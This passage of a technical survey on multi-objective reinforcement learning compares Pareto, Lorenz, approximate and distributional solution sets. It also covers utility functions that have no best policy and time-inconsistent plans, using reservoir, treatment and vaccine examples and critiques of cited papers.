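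B is also no longer the only policy left if the user accepts lotteries between policies. Running B with probability 10/13 and D otherwise gives expected returns of about (6.15, 6.15). Its lower return is higher than B's 5, but its total of about 12.3 is less than B's 13, so neither dominates the other.

Assuming a preference for fairness can make the set much smaller. Perny and colleagues describe a task with 20 successive decisions between two actions, in which every combination of choices divides the same total differently. All 2²⁰ value vectors, more than a million, are on the Pareto front, but only the two most even divisions are on the Lorenz front. In a variant of the task, however, each more even division has a lower total, so the Lorenz front also grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

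A policy on the Lorenz front isn't necessarily fair, either. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues (2024) compare (8, 0) with (3, 4). The first vector is very unequal, but it stays on the front because its total is 8 and the other's is 7.

Michailidis and colleagues tested the approach on planning a transport line in Xi'an and Amsterdam. They divided each city into 2 to 10 groups by house price, and each objective was the share of one group's travel demand that the line served. In Xi'an, a method for finding the Pareto front returned fewer than ten policies with up to three groups but more than sixty with ten groups. The basic Lorenz method returned fewer than ten for every number of groups. It also scored higher on Sen welfare, which is the total reward multiplied by a factor that falls as inequality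 rises. Policies of the kind the method was designed to find score well on this measure, so the result doesn't show that users with other preferences would benefit.

The user can also relax the fairness requirement with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. Michailidis and colleagues then check for Pareto dominance between vectors of the form

λ · sorted(v) + (1 − λ) · L(v)

They prove that raising λ never removes a policy from the front. At the reservoir, B remains the only policy up to λ = 0.6, and above that A and D return. C doesn't return even at λ = 1, because after sorting, B's (5, 8) is better than C's (4, 6) in both positions. Raising λ therefore doesn't restore the whole Pareto front. The approach still relies on the assumption that the user doesn't care which objective gets the larger amount.

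### Fairness with adjustable weights

A designer can narrow the class further by choosing a formula and leaving only its parameters unknown. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use the generalised Gini function. It sorts the results and takes a weighted sum, with the largest weight on the lowest result. With two objectives and a weight ω above 0.5 on the lower result, it is

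ω · lower + (1 − ω) · higher = (2ω − 1) · lower + (1 − ω) · total

The right-hand side rises with both parts of the Lorenz vector, so B is the best of the five reservoir policies for every ω between 0.5 and 1. If the user accepts lotteries, the even lottery between B and D is better than B when ω exceeds 8/13. At ω = 0.8, B scores 5.6 and the lottery about 6.15.

The formula is not linear in the original objectives, so the best action can again depend on past rewards. Two of the three algorithms in the paper therefore include those rewards in the state.

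Siddique and colleagues state that a convex coverage set always contains a best policy for this kind of function. This is true if the set includes lotteries over policies, but it can fail if only deterministic policies are allowed. In White's example, repeating one action forever gives (30, 0), (0, 30) or (10, 10), depending on the action. With a weight of 0.9 on the lower value and 0.1 on the higher, the policy that gives (10, 10) scores 10 and the other two score 3, yet a convex coverage set of these three policies leaves it out.

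In the experiments, a single neural network took the weights as input and learned policies for many weights at once. The tasks were protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, gathering three kinds of resources, and choosing advertisements for seven products. The version that used both memory and randomness had the highest welfare scores in all three tasks. It found about 15, 36 and 51 policies on average, while the linear-utility method it was based on found about 6, 20 and 52. Specifying the formula therefore made the results fairer but did not consistently make the sets smaller.

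### Accepting a small loss

The slack ε from the previous section, also called a tolerance, shrinks the set in another way. It keeps the class of utility functions wide but accepts policies that are only nearly as good. The resulting set is called an approximate Pareto front.

With a tolerance of 2, the reservoir operator needs only B and D. B's (8, 5) is within 2 units of A's (10, 0) in power and better in irrigation, and it is also within 2 units of C and E. D is needed because its 10 units of irrigation are 5 more than B's. B would be enough by itself only if the tolerance were 5 or more.

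A user with linear utility loses at most 2 units of utility this way, because the weights sum to 1. The same limit holds for a user who counts only the worse result. It doesn't hold for every increasing utility function. For example, the user who needs 6 units of irrigation can lose more.

Perny and colleagues use a percentage instead of a fixed amount, so a policy covers another if multiplying its results by 1 + ε makes them at least as high. To limit the number of policies, they divide the scale of each objective into bands whose upper limit is 1 + ε times the lower one. Two policies in the same band for every objective are within the tolerance of each other, so one of them is enough. If results range from 1 to K and there are d objectives, the approximate front needs at most

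⌈log K / log(1 + ε)⌉ᵈ⁻¹

policies, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. In the task with 20 decisions, a tolerance of 10% reduces the bound from more than a million policies to 146. But with a third objective on the same scale, the bound would be 146², or 21,316, so a tolerance alone doesn't solve the problem of many objectives.

Combining the tolerance with fairness reduces the number of policies needed further. For a task with 2³⁰ value vectors on both exact fronts, Perny and colleagues found that 8 policies were enough to approximate the Pareto front at a tolerance of 10%, and 2 were enough for the Lorenz front. Approximating the Lorenz front directly was also faster than approximating the Pareto front and then filtering it for fairness, taking an average of 4.8 seconds instead of 169.4 in random problems with 50 states and three objectives.

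### Small portfolios for a family of functions

A policy portfolio applies the same idea to a family of utility functions: for every function in the family, it contains a policy that is nearly optimal. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, build portfolios for the generalised p-means,

M_p(v) = ((v₁ᵖ + … + v_dᵖ) / d)^(1/p)

The parameter p represents how much the user cares about the worst-off objective. At p = 1, the function is the ordinary average. At p = 0, it is defined as the geometric mean, and at p = −∞ as the minimum. A portfolio is α-approximate if, for every p from −∞ to 1, one of its policies achieves at least a fraction α of the highest possible score.

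The p-mean of a fixed vector never falls as p rises, and the algorithm relies on this. Suppose the reservoir operator accepts lotteries. The even lottery between B and D scores about 6.15 at every p, because its results on the two objectives are equal. The highest score at p = 1 is B's 6.5, and no policy can exceed that at a lower p. The lottery therefore achieves at least 94% of the highest score at every p, so it is enough on its own for α = 0.94.

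In general, the algorithm finds the best policy for a very low p and then searches for a higher p up to which this policy is certain to be good enough. It finds the best policy for the new p and repeats until it reaches p = 1. The size of the portfolio is at most proportional to

ln κ / ln(1/α)

where κ is the ratio of the highest to the lowest possible reward. This bound doesn't depend on the number of objectives, which is a large advantage over the Pareto front. But raising α from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound about ten times as large. The guarantee also requires all rewards to be positive and assumes that one can find the best policy for any given p, which is often difficult with non-linear utility.

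Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi with four routes, aid for 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, and telephone calls to participants in an Indian maternal health programme. In the disaster task, four policies achieved at least 99.8% of the highest score at every value of p tested. Four randomly chosen policies achieved 60.9%, and the best policies for four random values of p achieved 88.8%. Finding this portfolio took 43 optimisations, while a version that used only four achieved 92.1%. In the health task, a single policy achieved 92.4%.

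These figures are relative to a fixed list of policies that Kim and colleagues had trained in advance, so "optimisation" meant picking the best policy from that list. The results show that a few policies can represent such a list well, but they don't show how reliably an agent could learn those policies from scratch. In the taxi task, a portfolio of three policies achieved 97%, but a portfolio of eight achieved only 87%. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to randomness in learning and the difficulty of finding exact optima.

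### When the class is too narrow

None of these guarantees covers a user whose real utility function is outside the assumed class. The table shows what four users could get from the reservoir with different sets of policies, without lotteries.

| User | All five policies | A, B and D | B and D | Only B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with w = 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5.3 |
| Cares only about power | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
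| Counts only the worse result | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Needs 6 units of irrigation, then wants power | 4 units of power | No power | No power | Requirement not met |

Keeping only B is ideal for the third user and bad for the other three. Fairness between objectives is the wrong assumption for the first user, who might govern a farming region that gets most of its power from elsewhere.

Lotteries can reduce some of this loss, but only if the policies they mix are still in the set. The fourth user can again get 6.4 units of power on average by mixing B and D, but not if only B is left in the set.

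The narrower assumption also had a drawback in the transport experiments. When Michailidis and colleagues averaged utility over many linear weights, the Lorenz method generally did worse than the Pareto method with up to six groups. With more groups, the Lorenz method did better even on this measure, probably because the Pareto method had too many policies to learn in 30,000 training steps. A narrower assumption can thus help even users whose utility functions don't satisfy it, if the wider set of policies is too hard to learn.

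If the assumption is too narrow, it removes options that the user never sees, so the user may not notice the mistake. Asking the user questions later can't bring back a policy that the agent never learned. An assumption that is too wide wastes computation, which the designer can measure. At the reservoir, extending the range of w from 0.4–0.7 to 0.3–0.8 adds only A and D to the set. If training two more policies doesn't take much computation, the operator has little reason to rely on the narrower range.

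## When each single run counts

Under ESR, where the user's satisfaction comes from each run, the averages in a value vector can hide what the user cares about most. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient who wants a treatment to be both effective and comfortable. Treatment A gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, so it is either effective or comfortable but never both. Treatment B always gives (0.45, 0.45). A averages (0.5, 0.5), which Pareto-dominates B.

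The patient wants a balance, and their utility is the product of the two results. A's product is 0 whichever way it turns out, while B's is 0.2025. The patient will probably have the treatment only once and so prefers B, but an algorithm that looks for the Pareto front discards B.

Averages can also mislead when the user likes to gamble. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) compares two options for a user whose utility is the sum of the squared results. One option gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The other gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. The averages are (3, 3) and (1.9, 2.9), so the first option looks better in both objectives. But its average utility is 19, while the second option's is 19.4, because squaring turns the rare 10 into 100.

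Under ESR, a lottery can dominate a policy on average and still have lower utility. In the reservoir example, suppose each of the five policies gives the same result in every run. The lottery that picks B with probability 0.6 and D otherwise still dominates C on average, with 7 units of irrigation, but in 60% of runs the farmers get only 5. Now take a user who needs 6 units in every run and values power only in runs that meet this need. For this user, C has a utility of 4. The lottery has a utility of 0, because its runs with B have too little irrigation and its runs with D have no power.

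Under ESR, a lottery's utility is the weighted average of the utilities of the policies in it, so it can't be higher than the best policy's utility. A coverage set therefore never has to include lotteries between policies. But a convex coverage set is no longer enough for every increasing utility function, and policy C has to stay in the set even if the user accepts lotteries.

Users with linear utility are unaffected, and a convex coverage set still contains a best policy for each of them.

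### Comparing distributions instead of averages

Since value vectors aren't enough under ESR, the agent has to keep the whole distribution of each policy's returns until the utility function is known. It also needs a rule for discarding policies.

Economists have such a rule for a single objective, called first-order stochastic dominance. Let F_X(z) be the probability that the result X is at most z, known as the cumulative distribution function (CDF). X dominates Y if

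F_X(z) ≤ F_Y(z) for every z

Suppose one policy produces 4 or 10 units of power with equal probability, and a second produces 3 or 8, also with equal probability. When the runs of each policy are sorted from worst to best, 4 is above 3 and 10 is above 8, so the first policy dominates the second, and everyone who wants more power prefers it. A third policy always produces 6 units. This is less than the first policy's average of 7, but the first doesn't dominate the third, because a user who needs at least 5 units in every run would choose the third.

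With one objective, this test is exact. If X dominates Y, every user with an increasing utility function likes X at least as much as Y. If F_X(z) is higher than F_Y(z) for some z, a user who cares only about exceeding z prefers Y.

With two objectives, the usual version of the test uses the joint CDF, the probability that both results are at or below given levels:

F_X(v) = P(X₁ ≤ v₁ and X₂ ≤ v₂)

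Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues say that X ESR-dominates Y if F_X is never above F_Y and is below it at some point. Their ESR set contains every policy that no other policy ESR-dominates.

In one example, a traveller has to choose one of five vaccines, each rated from 0 to 5 for safety and effectiveness. Vaccine 3 averages 3.8 for safety and 3.5 for effectiveness, vaccine 1 averages 3.7 and 1.85, and the Pareto front contains only vaccine 3. But vaccine 3 has a 20% chance of a safety rating of 1, while vaccine 1's safety rating never falls below 2. A traveller who worries mostly about severe side effects could prefer vaccine 1, and the ESR set contains both. An algorithm that counted the outcomes of each vaccine in a table recovered this set after about 120,000 trials.

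### The distributional undominated set

Röpke and colleagues use a slightly stricter rule. One policy distributionally dominates another if its joint CDF is never higher and its results on at least one objective, taken alone, strictly dominate the other's. The distributional undominated set (DUS) contains all policies that no other policy dominates in this way.

Both treatments belong to the DUS because neither dominates the other. B's results are always at or below (0.5, 0.5) and A's never are, so B's CDF is higher at that point. But A gives (0, 1) half of the time and B's results are never at or below (0, 1), so A's CDF is higher there.

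The DUS always includes the whole Pareto front. A lower CDF means a higher average, so if one policy distributionally dominates another, its value vector also Pareto-dominates the other's. Since no policy Pareto-dominates a policy on the front, none distributionally dominates it either.

The DUS can still contain policies that nobody needs, because it compares policies only in pairs. Suppose policy 1 always gives (1, 5), policy 2 always gives (5, 1), and policy 3 gives (1, 3) or (3, 1) with equal probability. Neither policy 1 nor policy 2 dominates policy 3, but a coin toss between the first two does. The coin toss's expected utility is the average of the utilities of policies 1 and 2, so a user who prefers the coin toss to policy 3 must prefer at least one of those two policies to policy 3.

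The convex distributional undominated set (CDUS) excludes policies that are dominated by a mixture of other policies. A linear program can test for this. It chooses mixing probabilities that maximise the total gap across the individual objectives, while keeping the mixture's joint CDF at or below that of the policy being tested. If the total gap is positive, the policy can be removed.

The CDUS is part of the DUS and includes the convex hull. It overlaps with the Pareto front, but neither contains the other. Policy 3 in the example averages (2, 2), which neither (1, 5) nor (5, 1) dominates, so it is on the front but not in the CDUS. Röpke and colleagues show the reverse by comparing a policy that always gives (2, 5) with one that gives (1, 5) or (3, 3) with equal probability. The second policy averages (2, 4), which (2, 5) dominates, so it isn't on the front. It is still in the CDUS, and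 a user who gets no benefit from fewer than 3 units of the first objective would choose it.

If the reservoir policies give the same result in every run, the DUS and the CDUS both consist of A, B, C and D. A mixture can dominate a guaranteed result only if every result the mixture might give is at least as high in both objectives. No mixture of the other policies meets this condition for C. The two sets start to differ from the Pareto front when results vary between runs.

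### How large the sets become

To learn the DUS, Röpke and colleagues extended Pareto Q-learning, an algorithm that stores a set of value vectors for each action in each state. Their version, DIMOQ, stores a set of return distributions instead. It first estimates the transition probabilities from random walks. To update an action, it picks one undominated distribution for each possible next state, adds the immediate reward and weights the results by the transition probabilities. It repeats this for every combination, so two next states with 20 distributions each give 400 new distributions. To limit this growth, DIMOQ rounds the distributions and clusters similar ones when a set exceeds a fixed size.

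They tested DIMOQ on random MOMDPs with two objectives, in three sizes. They ran each size with five random seeds, using 50,000 random walks and 2,000 training episodes per seed. The table shows the average runtime on one processor core, size of the DUS, and share of the DUS that belonged to each smaller set.

| States, actions, steps | Runtime | DUS | CDUS | Pareto front | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
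| 5, 2, 3 | 1 min | 13 | 95.7% | 39.9% | 36.1% |
| 10, 3, 5 | 1 h 49 min | 372 | 61.3% | 6.3% | 2.9% |
| 15, 4, 7 | 17 h 1 min | 639 | 53.0% | 3.4% | 1.3% |

In the largest problems, the Pareto front had roughly 22 policies and the convex hull about 9. Choosing among hundreds of distributions is much harder for a user than choosing among 22 pairs of numbers, and even the CDUS kept more than half of the distributions. Runtimes ranged from under 10 hours to almost 28 hours, which is long for problems with 15 states. Röpke and colleagues expect real problems to have more structure than random ones. The counts are also approximate, because DIMOQ rounds and clusters distributions while it learns.

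The extra policies can give a user more utility. In one sample problem, a user whose utility is the product of the results got 34.87 from the best policy on the Pareto front and 49.59 from the best policy in the DUS, about 42% more. A user who counts only the worse result got 5.37 from the Pareto front and 6.49 from the DUS. The same policy was best for both users, and its value vector was Pareto-dominated.

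### A gap in the guarantee

The test is exact with one objective, but with two, some users can prefer a policy that the joint CDF rules out. Consider two policies:

- X gives (0.01, 1) or (1, 0), each with probability one half.
- Y gives (0, 0) or (1, 1), each with probability one half.

X's joint CDF is never above Y's. For example, Y has a 50% chance of being at or below (0.5, 0.5), while X has none. X is also strictly better in the first objective alone, where its results are 0.01 or 1 instead of 0 or 1. X therefore distributionally dominates Y, and both the ESR set and the DUS would exclude Y.

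A user might have the utility u(v) = v₁ + v₂ + v₁v₂, which is strictly increasing when results aren't negative. X gives this user a utility of 1.02 or 1, an average of 1.01, while Y gives 0 or 3, an average of 1.5. The user therefore prefers Y, which the algorithm has discarded.

The difficulty comes from how the objectives vary together. Vectors, unlike single numbers, can't be ranked from worst to best. With Y, good results on both objectives come in the same run, which matters to a user who values each objective more when the other is high.

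The theorem holds with an added condition on the cross-derivative, ∂²u/∂v₁∂v₂, which measures how the value of a little more of one objective changes as the other rises. If the cross-derivative is never positive, users with utility function u like X at least as much as Y whenever X's joint CDF is never higher than Y's.

Perez (2018), in *Modularity Classes and Boundary Effects in Multivariate Stochastic Dominance*, shows why, using integration by parts. If all results lie between 0 and 1, the difference E[u(X)] − E[u(Y)] is the sum of three terms:

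∫ u₁(s, 1) [F_Y₁(s) − F_X₁(s)] ds

+ ∫ u₂(1, t) [F_Y₂(t) − F_X₂(t)] dt

+ ∬ u₁₂(s, t) [F_X(s, t) − F_Y(s, t)] ds dt

u₁ and u₂ are the rates at which utility rises with each objective, u₁₂ is the cross-derivative, and F_X₁ is the marginal CDF of X's first result. The first two terms can't be negative, because utility is increasing and X is at least as good in each objective. In the third term, the bracket is never positive. If u₁₂ isn't positive either, the third term can't be negative, and X is at least as good overall. If u₁₂ is positive, the third term is zero or negative and can make X worse overall. For the user above, u₁₂ is 1 everywhere, and the three terms are 0.01, 0 and −0.5. They add up to −0.49, which equals 1.01 − 1.5.

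Economists call users who meet the condition multivariate risk-averse. These users never prefer a coin toss between (0, 0) and (1, 1), which risks the worst outcome in both objectives at once, to one between (0, 1) and (1, 0). Users with linear utility are indifferent between the two tosses, because their cross-derivative is 0. A user whose utility is the square root of the total also meets the condition, since more of one objective makes gains in the other less valuable.

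The patient in the treatment example doesn't meet this condition, because their utility is a product, which has a cross-derivative of 1. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the user who motivates the new sets. The set happens to include treatment B, because A doesn't dominate it, but a different pair of treatments could have turned out like X and Y, where the product averages 0.005 for X and 0.5 for Y.

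Several other functions that reward balance also fall outside the guarantee. The user who counts only the worse result gets 1 from (1, 1) and 0 from (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and so prefers the second coin toss. The same is true of the Chebyshev function with an optimistic reference point and the generalised Gini function with a larger weight on the lower result. Both users in the sample problem had functions of this kind, so although they gained from the larger set, it was not guaranteed to contain their best policy.

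The gap disappears if the two objectives vary independently under every policy, because one can then match the results for each objective separately. Röpke and colleagues point out that the work on the ESR set implicitly assumes this independence. The assumption would rarely hold at a reservoir, because the same rainfall and releases affect both power and irrigation.

### Tests that cover other users

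If the cross-derivative is never negative, as with the product, a different test works. Perez proves that these users like X at least as much as Y if X is at least as good in each objective by itself and, for any pair of thresholds, at least as likely to exceed both at once. X fails this test in the example because it never exceeds 0.5 in both objectives, while Y does so half the time.

Statisticians use "lower orthant order" for the comparison based on falling below both thresholds and "upper orthant order" for the one based on exceeding both (*Stochastic ordering in multivariate extremes*, 2022). With a single objective, the two comparisons are the same, since a result that isn't above a threshold must be at or below it. With two objectives, a result can be above one threshold and below the other. Hayes and colleagues offer a version of each comparison as interchangeable ways to check ESR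 dominance, but the two disagree about X and Y.

A policy can pass both tests against another and still be worse under some increasing utility functions. Suppose one policy gives (1, 0), (0, 1) or (2, 2), each with probability 1/3. Another gives (0, 0) or (1, 1), each with probability 1/3, and (0, 2) or (2, 0), each with probability 1/6. The first policy passes both tests against the second. But a user who wants a total of at least 2 is satisfied in one third of the first policy's runs and two thirds of the second's.

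A complete test must consider every standard that such a user might set. An upper set is a set of results that, if it contains one result, also contains every result at least as high in all objectives. For example, the results that meet the standard "a total of at least 2" form an upper set, and so do those that meet "at least 6 units of irrigation". *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) proves that X gives at least as much average utility as Y for every increasing utility function exactly when, for every upper set, X is at least as likely as Y to land in it. This test discards fewer policies than the joint CDF does, so the resulting set can be even larger than the DUS.

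Cai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the gap with a definition under which one policy dominates another only if their return distributions differ and the first has at least as much average utility for every non-decreasing utility function. They prove that, with this definition, any policy that is best for some strictly increasing utility function is undominated. In the example, X no longer dominates Y, because the user with u(v) = v₁ + v₂ + v₁v₂ gets more average utility from Y.

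Their algorithm uses neural networks to generate a varied collection of increasing utility functions and trains one policy for each, so it doesn't have to check this definition. The state includes the rewards collected so far, and without discounting, the agent's reward at each step is the resulting increase in utility. These increases add up to the utility of the final total minus a constant, so an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise the average utility of single runs. The best policy for each generated function is guaranteed to belong to the set. Users whose utility function is unlike any of the generated ones may not find their best policy.

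### Work in 2026

Later papers sometimes omit the sign condition. Hayes and colleagues (2021) include it in their main theorem, but a later theorem in the same paper extends the conclusion to all monotonically increasing utility functions. Röpke and colleagues keep the condition and give a counterexample to the general claim in an appendix. But Rodriguez-Soto (2026), citing Röpke and colleagues, writes that any user with a strictly increasing utility function would prefer a policy whose returns stochastically dominate another's. He concludes, under a separate assumption about stationary policies, that the DUS contains a best policy for every continuous, strictly increasing utility function. A one-step task whose two actions are X and Y contradicts this, because the DUS contains only X. His proof that best policies exist for continuous functions doesn't depend on the claim.

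Other recent work starts from a given utility function, so it doesn't need to decide which policies to discard. *AETDICE* (2026) treats SER and ESR as the two central paradigms for non-linear utility. According to the paper, the functions used with SER are typically concave, which favours balanced averages, while those used with ESR don't have to be concave. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about fairness within each run. Like the method of Cai and colleagues, its method includes the rewards so far in the state and rewards the agent for each increase in welfare.

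Mertens and colleagues argue that a user may care about single steps, whole runs and long-run averages in the same problem. In their example, an employer assigns three workers to three tasks that involve toxic substances each day for a month. A high dose in one day can cause immediate harm, which calls for utility per step. The total dose over a month can cause another kind of harm, which calls for ESR, and the average dose over years can cause yet another, which calls for SER.

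With the numbers Mertens and colleagues use, the timescales can conflict. The daily harm curve is steepest at a dose of 25 and the monthly curve at a total of 400. On the most toxic task, the most skilled worker gets an average dose of 17.5 a day, which is below 25 but adds up to 525 over 30 days, well above 400. The other two workers would get 28 and 56 a day on that task, so rotating the workers lowers the most skilled worker's monthly total but puts the others above 25 on the days they do it. They report that the three criteria lead to different schedules, and that combining them leads to yet another. They know of no method that optimises for all three timescales at once, even when the utility functions are known.

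## Utility functions with no best policy

Some utility functions have no policy that maximises them, and some clear preferences cannot be expressed by any utility function. Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez (2024), in *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers overlook both facts when they treat the undominated set as the most general solution to a MOMDP. Some of these cases matter less in practice than others. Rodriguez-Soto extended the analysis to ESR in 2026.

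### A limit that no policy reaches

Rodriguez-Soto describes a task with one decision. One action gives a reward of (1, 0), the other gives (0, 1), and the task ends. If the agent picks the first action with probability p, the value vector is (p, 1 − p). The user's utility function is

u(x, y) = x/2 + y + 1, if x > 0

u(x, y) = x/2 + y, otherwise

This user cares twice as much about the second objective as about the first, but gets a bonus of 1 as long as the agent doesn't neglect the first one completely. The function is strictly increasing. For any p above 0, the utility under SER is p/2 + (1 − p) + 1 = 2 − p/2.

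| Probability p | Value vector | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.75 |
| 0.1 | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.95 |
| 0.01 | (0.01, 0.99) | 1.995 |
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Lowering p improves the policy as long as p stays above 0, but the bonus disappears at 0, so no policy is best. Every policy in this task is on the Pareto front, because gaining some of one objective always means losing the same amount of the other. A user can therefore have the whole front and still find no best policy on it.

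The wording of a contract can cause the same problem at the reservoir. An operator who needs an average of at least 6 units of irrigation gets the most power from the earlier lottery that runs B with probability 0.8 and D otherwise, which gives (6.4, 6). If the contract demands *more than* 6 units, this lottery no longer meets it. Running B with probability 0.79 does, and gives 6.32 units of power. Raising the probability to 0.799 also meets the contract and gives 6.392. The operator can always get closer to 6.4 but can't reach it.

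### When a best policy exists

A finite list of policies always includes at least one with the highest utility. An operator who chooses among the five reservoir policies without using lotteries therefore has a best policy under any utility function.

Ruling out randomness isn't always enough to guarantee a best policy, since a task that never ends can have infinitely many deterministic policies with memory. In another of Rodriguez-Soto's examples, the agent chooses between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1000) at every step, with γ = 0.1. The utility is the sum of the two returns if both are positive, and slightly negative otherwise. The agent should take the first action at some point, but as late as possible. Taking it once, on the first step, gives a utility of about 112. Waiting until the second step gives 1,011, and waiting until the third gives 1,101. Longer waits bring the utility closer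 to a limit of about 1,111, but no policy reaches it, because an agent that waits forever gets a negative utility.

Rodriguez-Soto proves that, under SER, every continuous utility function has a best policy for a given starting state, provided that the MOMDP is finite and the user accepts stochastic policies. A function is continuous if it has no jumps, so small changes in the results cause only small changes in utility. The value vectors of all policies form a solid with finitely many corners, each of which belongs to a deterministic stationary policy. This solid is bounded and includes its surface, so by the extreme value theorem a continuous function reaches its maximum at some point in it. Some stationary policy has that point as its value vector.

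The one-decision task has no best policy because of the jump at x = 0. If the bonus instead grew steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.1, the best policy would be p = 0.1, with a utility of 1.95. The contract for *at least* 6 units also creates a jump, but it has a best policy because a result of exactly 6 counts as a success.

Even without a best policy, the user can usually get very close to the limit. With p = 0.02, the utility in the one-decision task is 1.99. If the utility function is increasing and is defined at the ideal point, which combines the highest achievable value of each objective, no policy can have a higher utility than that point. The utilities therefore have a finite upper limit, and some policy comes as close to it as the user wants.

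The 2024 paper has an example without such a limit. It uses the same one-decision task with a utility of 1/|x − y|, or 0 if x = y. The utility is 50 for p = 0.51, 500 for p = 0.501 and 0 for p = 0.5, so every policy is far worse than some other policy. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call the function strictly increasing because no value vector in the task dominates another, so the function can't violate the condition. But its value falls from 1 at (1, 0) to 0.5 at (2, 0), so it doesn't describe a user who wants more of both objectives. The 2026 example describes such a user better.

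A nearly optimal policy next to a jump is fragile, though. The policies with p = 0.01 and p = 0 differ by only 0.01 in each objective, but their utilities differ by almost 1. An agent that estimates value vectors with a small error could easily confuse them.

### What holds for single runs

Under ESR, the one-decision task does have a best policy. Every run ends at (1, 0), with a utility of 1.5, or at (0, 1), with a utility of 1, so the agent should always take the first action. More generally, a task with a fixed number of steps and finitely many possible runs has finitely many deterministic policies with memory. Randomising can't beat the best of them under ESR, so every utility function has a best policy. This argument doesn't cover tasks that never end, and Rodriguez-Soto presents the example with the postponed action as a counterexample for ESR.

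For linear utility functions, he proves that some deterministic stationary policy is best from every state under ESR. His result for continuous functions depends on the unproved assumption that any return a policy can produce is also a possible return of some stationary policy. He conjectures that this is true in every finite MDP. He concludes that, if so, every continuous function has a stationary best policy for each starting state.

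That conclusion doesn't follow, because the assumption is about which returns are possible, not how likely they are. In the earlier two-step task, the first step gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, and the agent then chooses one of the same two rewards. If the utility is the lower of the two totals, which is a continuous function, an agent that remembers the first reward can always reach (4, 4), for a utility of 4. A stationary policy can't take the first reward into account, so it reaches (4, 4) in only half of all runs and averages 2. A stationary policy that chooses at random can produce every possible return, so the assumption holds even though the conclusion is false. The 2024 paper also includes a warning that stationary policies might not be enough under ESR.

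If the agent may use memory, a continuous utility function has a best policy under ESR in a finite MOMDP. Let W be the highest expected utility that the agent can still approach after a given history. Since there are finitely many actions, at least one keeps the expected value of W at its current level, and a policy can always choose such an action. As the run goes on, discounting makes the remaining rewards too small to change the utility noticeably, so W approaches the utility of the run. This policy's expected utility therefore equals the initial value of W, which no policy can exceed.

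### Plans that conflict between states

So far, this section has covered whether a best policy exists for one starting state. In an ordinary finite MDP with a single reward, one policy is best from every state. Rodriguez-Soto shows that with several objectives there may be no such policy, even if the utility function is smooth and strictly increasing.

His example has two steps and no discounting. In the first state, the only action gives (1, 0) and leads to the second state. There the agent chooses between (2, 20) and (3, 1), and the task ends. The utility function is

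u(x, y) = √(x² + 1) + y/20

| Choice in the second state | Total from the first state | Utility | Total from the second state | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 20) | (3, 20) | 4.16 | (2, 20) | 3.24 |
| (3, 1) | (4, 1) | 4.17 | (3, 1) | 3.21 |

An agent that starts in the first state should plan to take (3, 1), but an agent that starts in the second should take (2, 20). Both choose between 1 more unit of the first objective and 19 more units of the second. The 19 units add 19/20 = 0.95 to the utility for either agent. The value of the extra unit depends on how much of the first objective the agent already has, because the square-root term gets steeper as x grows. The extra unit adds about 0.96 for the agent that starts in the first state, whose total goes from 3 to 4, but about 0.93 for the agent that starts in the second, whose total goes from 2 to 3.

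The utility function curves upwards in x, so choosing at random between the two options in the second state never gives a higher utility than the better option. Each start therefore still has exactly one best stationary policy, and the two policies differ.

This result does not apply to policies that can depend on time. The agent can take (2, 20) if it reaches the second state at the first step, and (3, 1) if it reaches it at the second step. This policy is best from both starts. Rodriguez-Soto says his negative results also cover non-stationary policies, but his proof describes each policy by a single probability of choosing (2, 20), wherever the run began, so it covers only stationary policies.

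The conflict returns if the user reconsiders partway through. Suppose the agent started in the first state, has collected (1, 0) and is now in the second. If the user applies the utility function only to the rewards still to come, the user will prefer (2, 20) and want to abandon the plan. The agent makes this choice only once, so no policy can satisfy the user at both moments, even one that keeps track of time.

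Rodriguez-Soto calls such policies contradictory because they look optimal at the start but later seem to take bad actions. In financial mathematics, objectives that lead to such policies are called time-inconsistent. *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk--Reward Optimization* (2026) describes the usual solution, a pre-commitment strategy, which the decision maker chooses at the start and follows from then on.

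Contradictory policies result from non-linear utility, not from the number of objectives. Rodriguez-Soto considers them exclusive to problems with several objectives, but his own paper has an example with one reward under ESR. The agent first receives 10 units, then chooses between a certain 19 and an even chance of 10 or 30. The user's utility is 10 for the first 10 units of reward, and it rises by 19 for each unit between 10 and 20 and by 10 for each unit above that. If the first 10 units the agent received are counted, the gamble gives a total of 20 or 40, with an average utility of 300, while the certain option has a utility of 290. If they are not counted, the gamble averages 155 and the certain option has 181, so the better choice changes.

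### Counting what has already happened

The contradiction depends on the user ignoring past rewards. If the user adds the (1, 0) the agent has already collected, the comparison in the second state is again 4.17 against 4.16, and the original plan is still best.

For many users, the utility function should count past rewards. If a user cares only about the smaller of two totals and the agent has already collected (5, 0), taking (0, 5) next is better than taking (2, 2), because the totals become (5, 5) instead of (7, 2). The same utility function would rank (2, 2) higher if it were applied only to the remaining rewards.

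Ignoring past rewards can also be right. If a new operator takes over the reservoir in July and is judged only on the results from then on, they have no reason to follow the old operator's plan, even if it was the best one for the whole year. Whether past rewards count depends on the user, so the designer has to find out.

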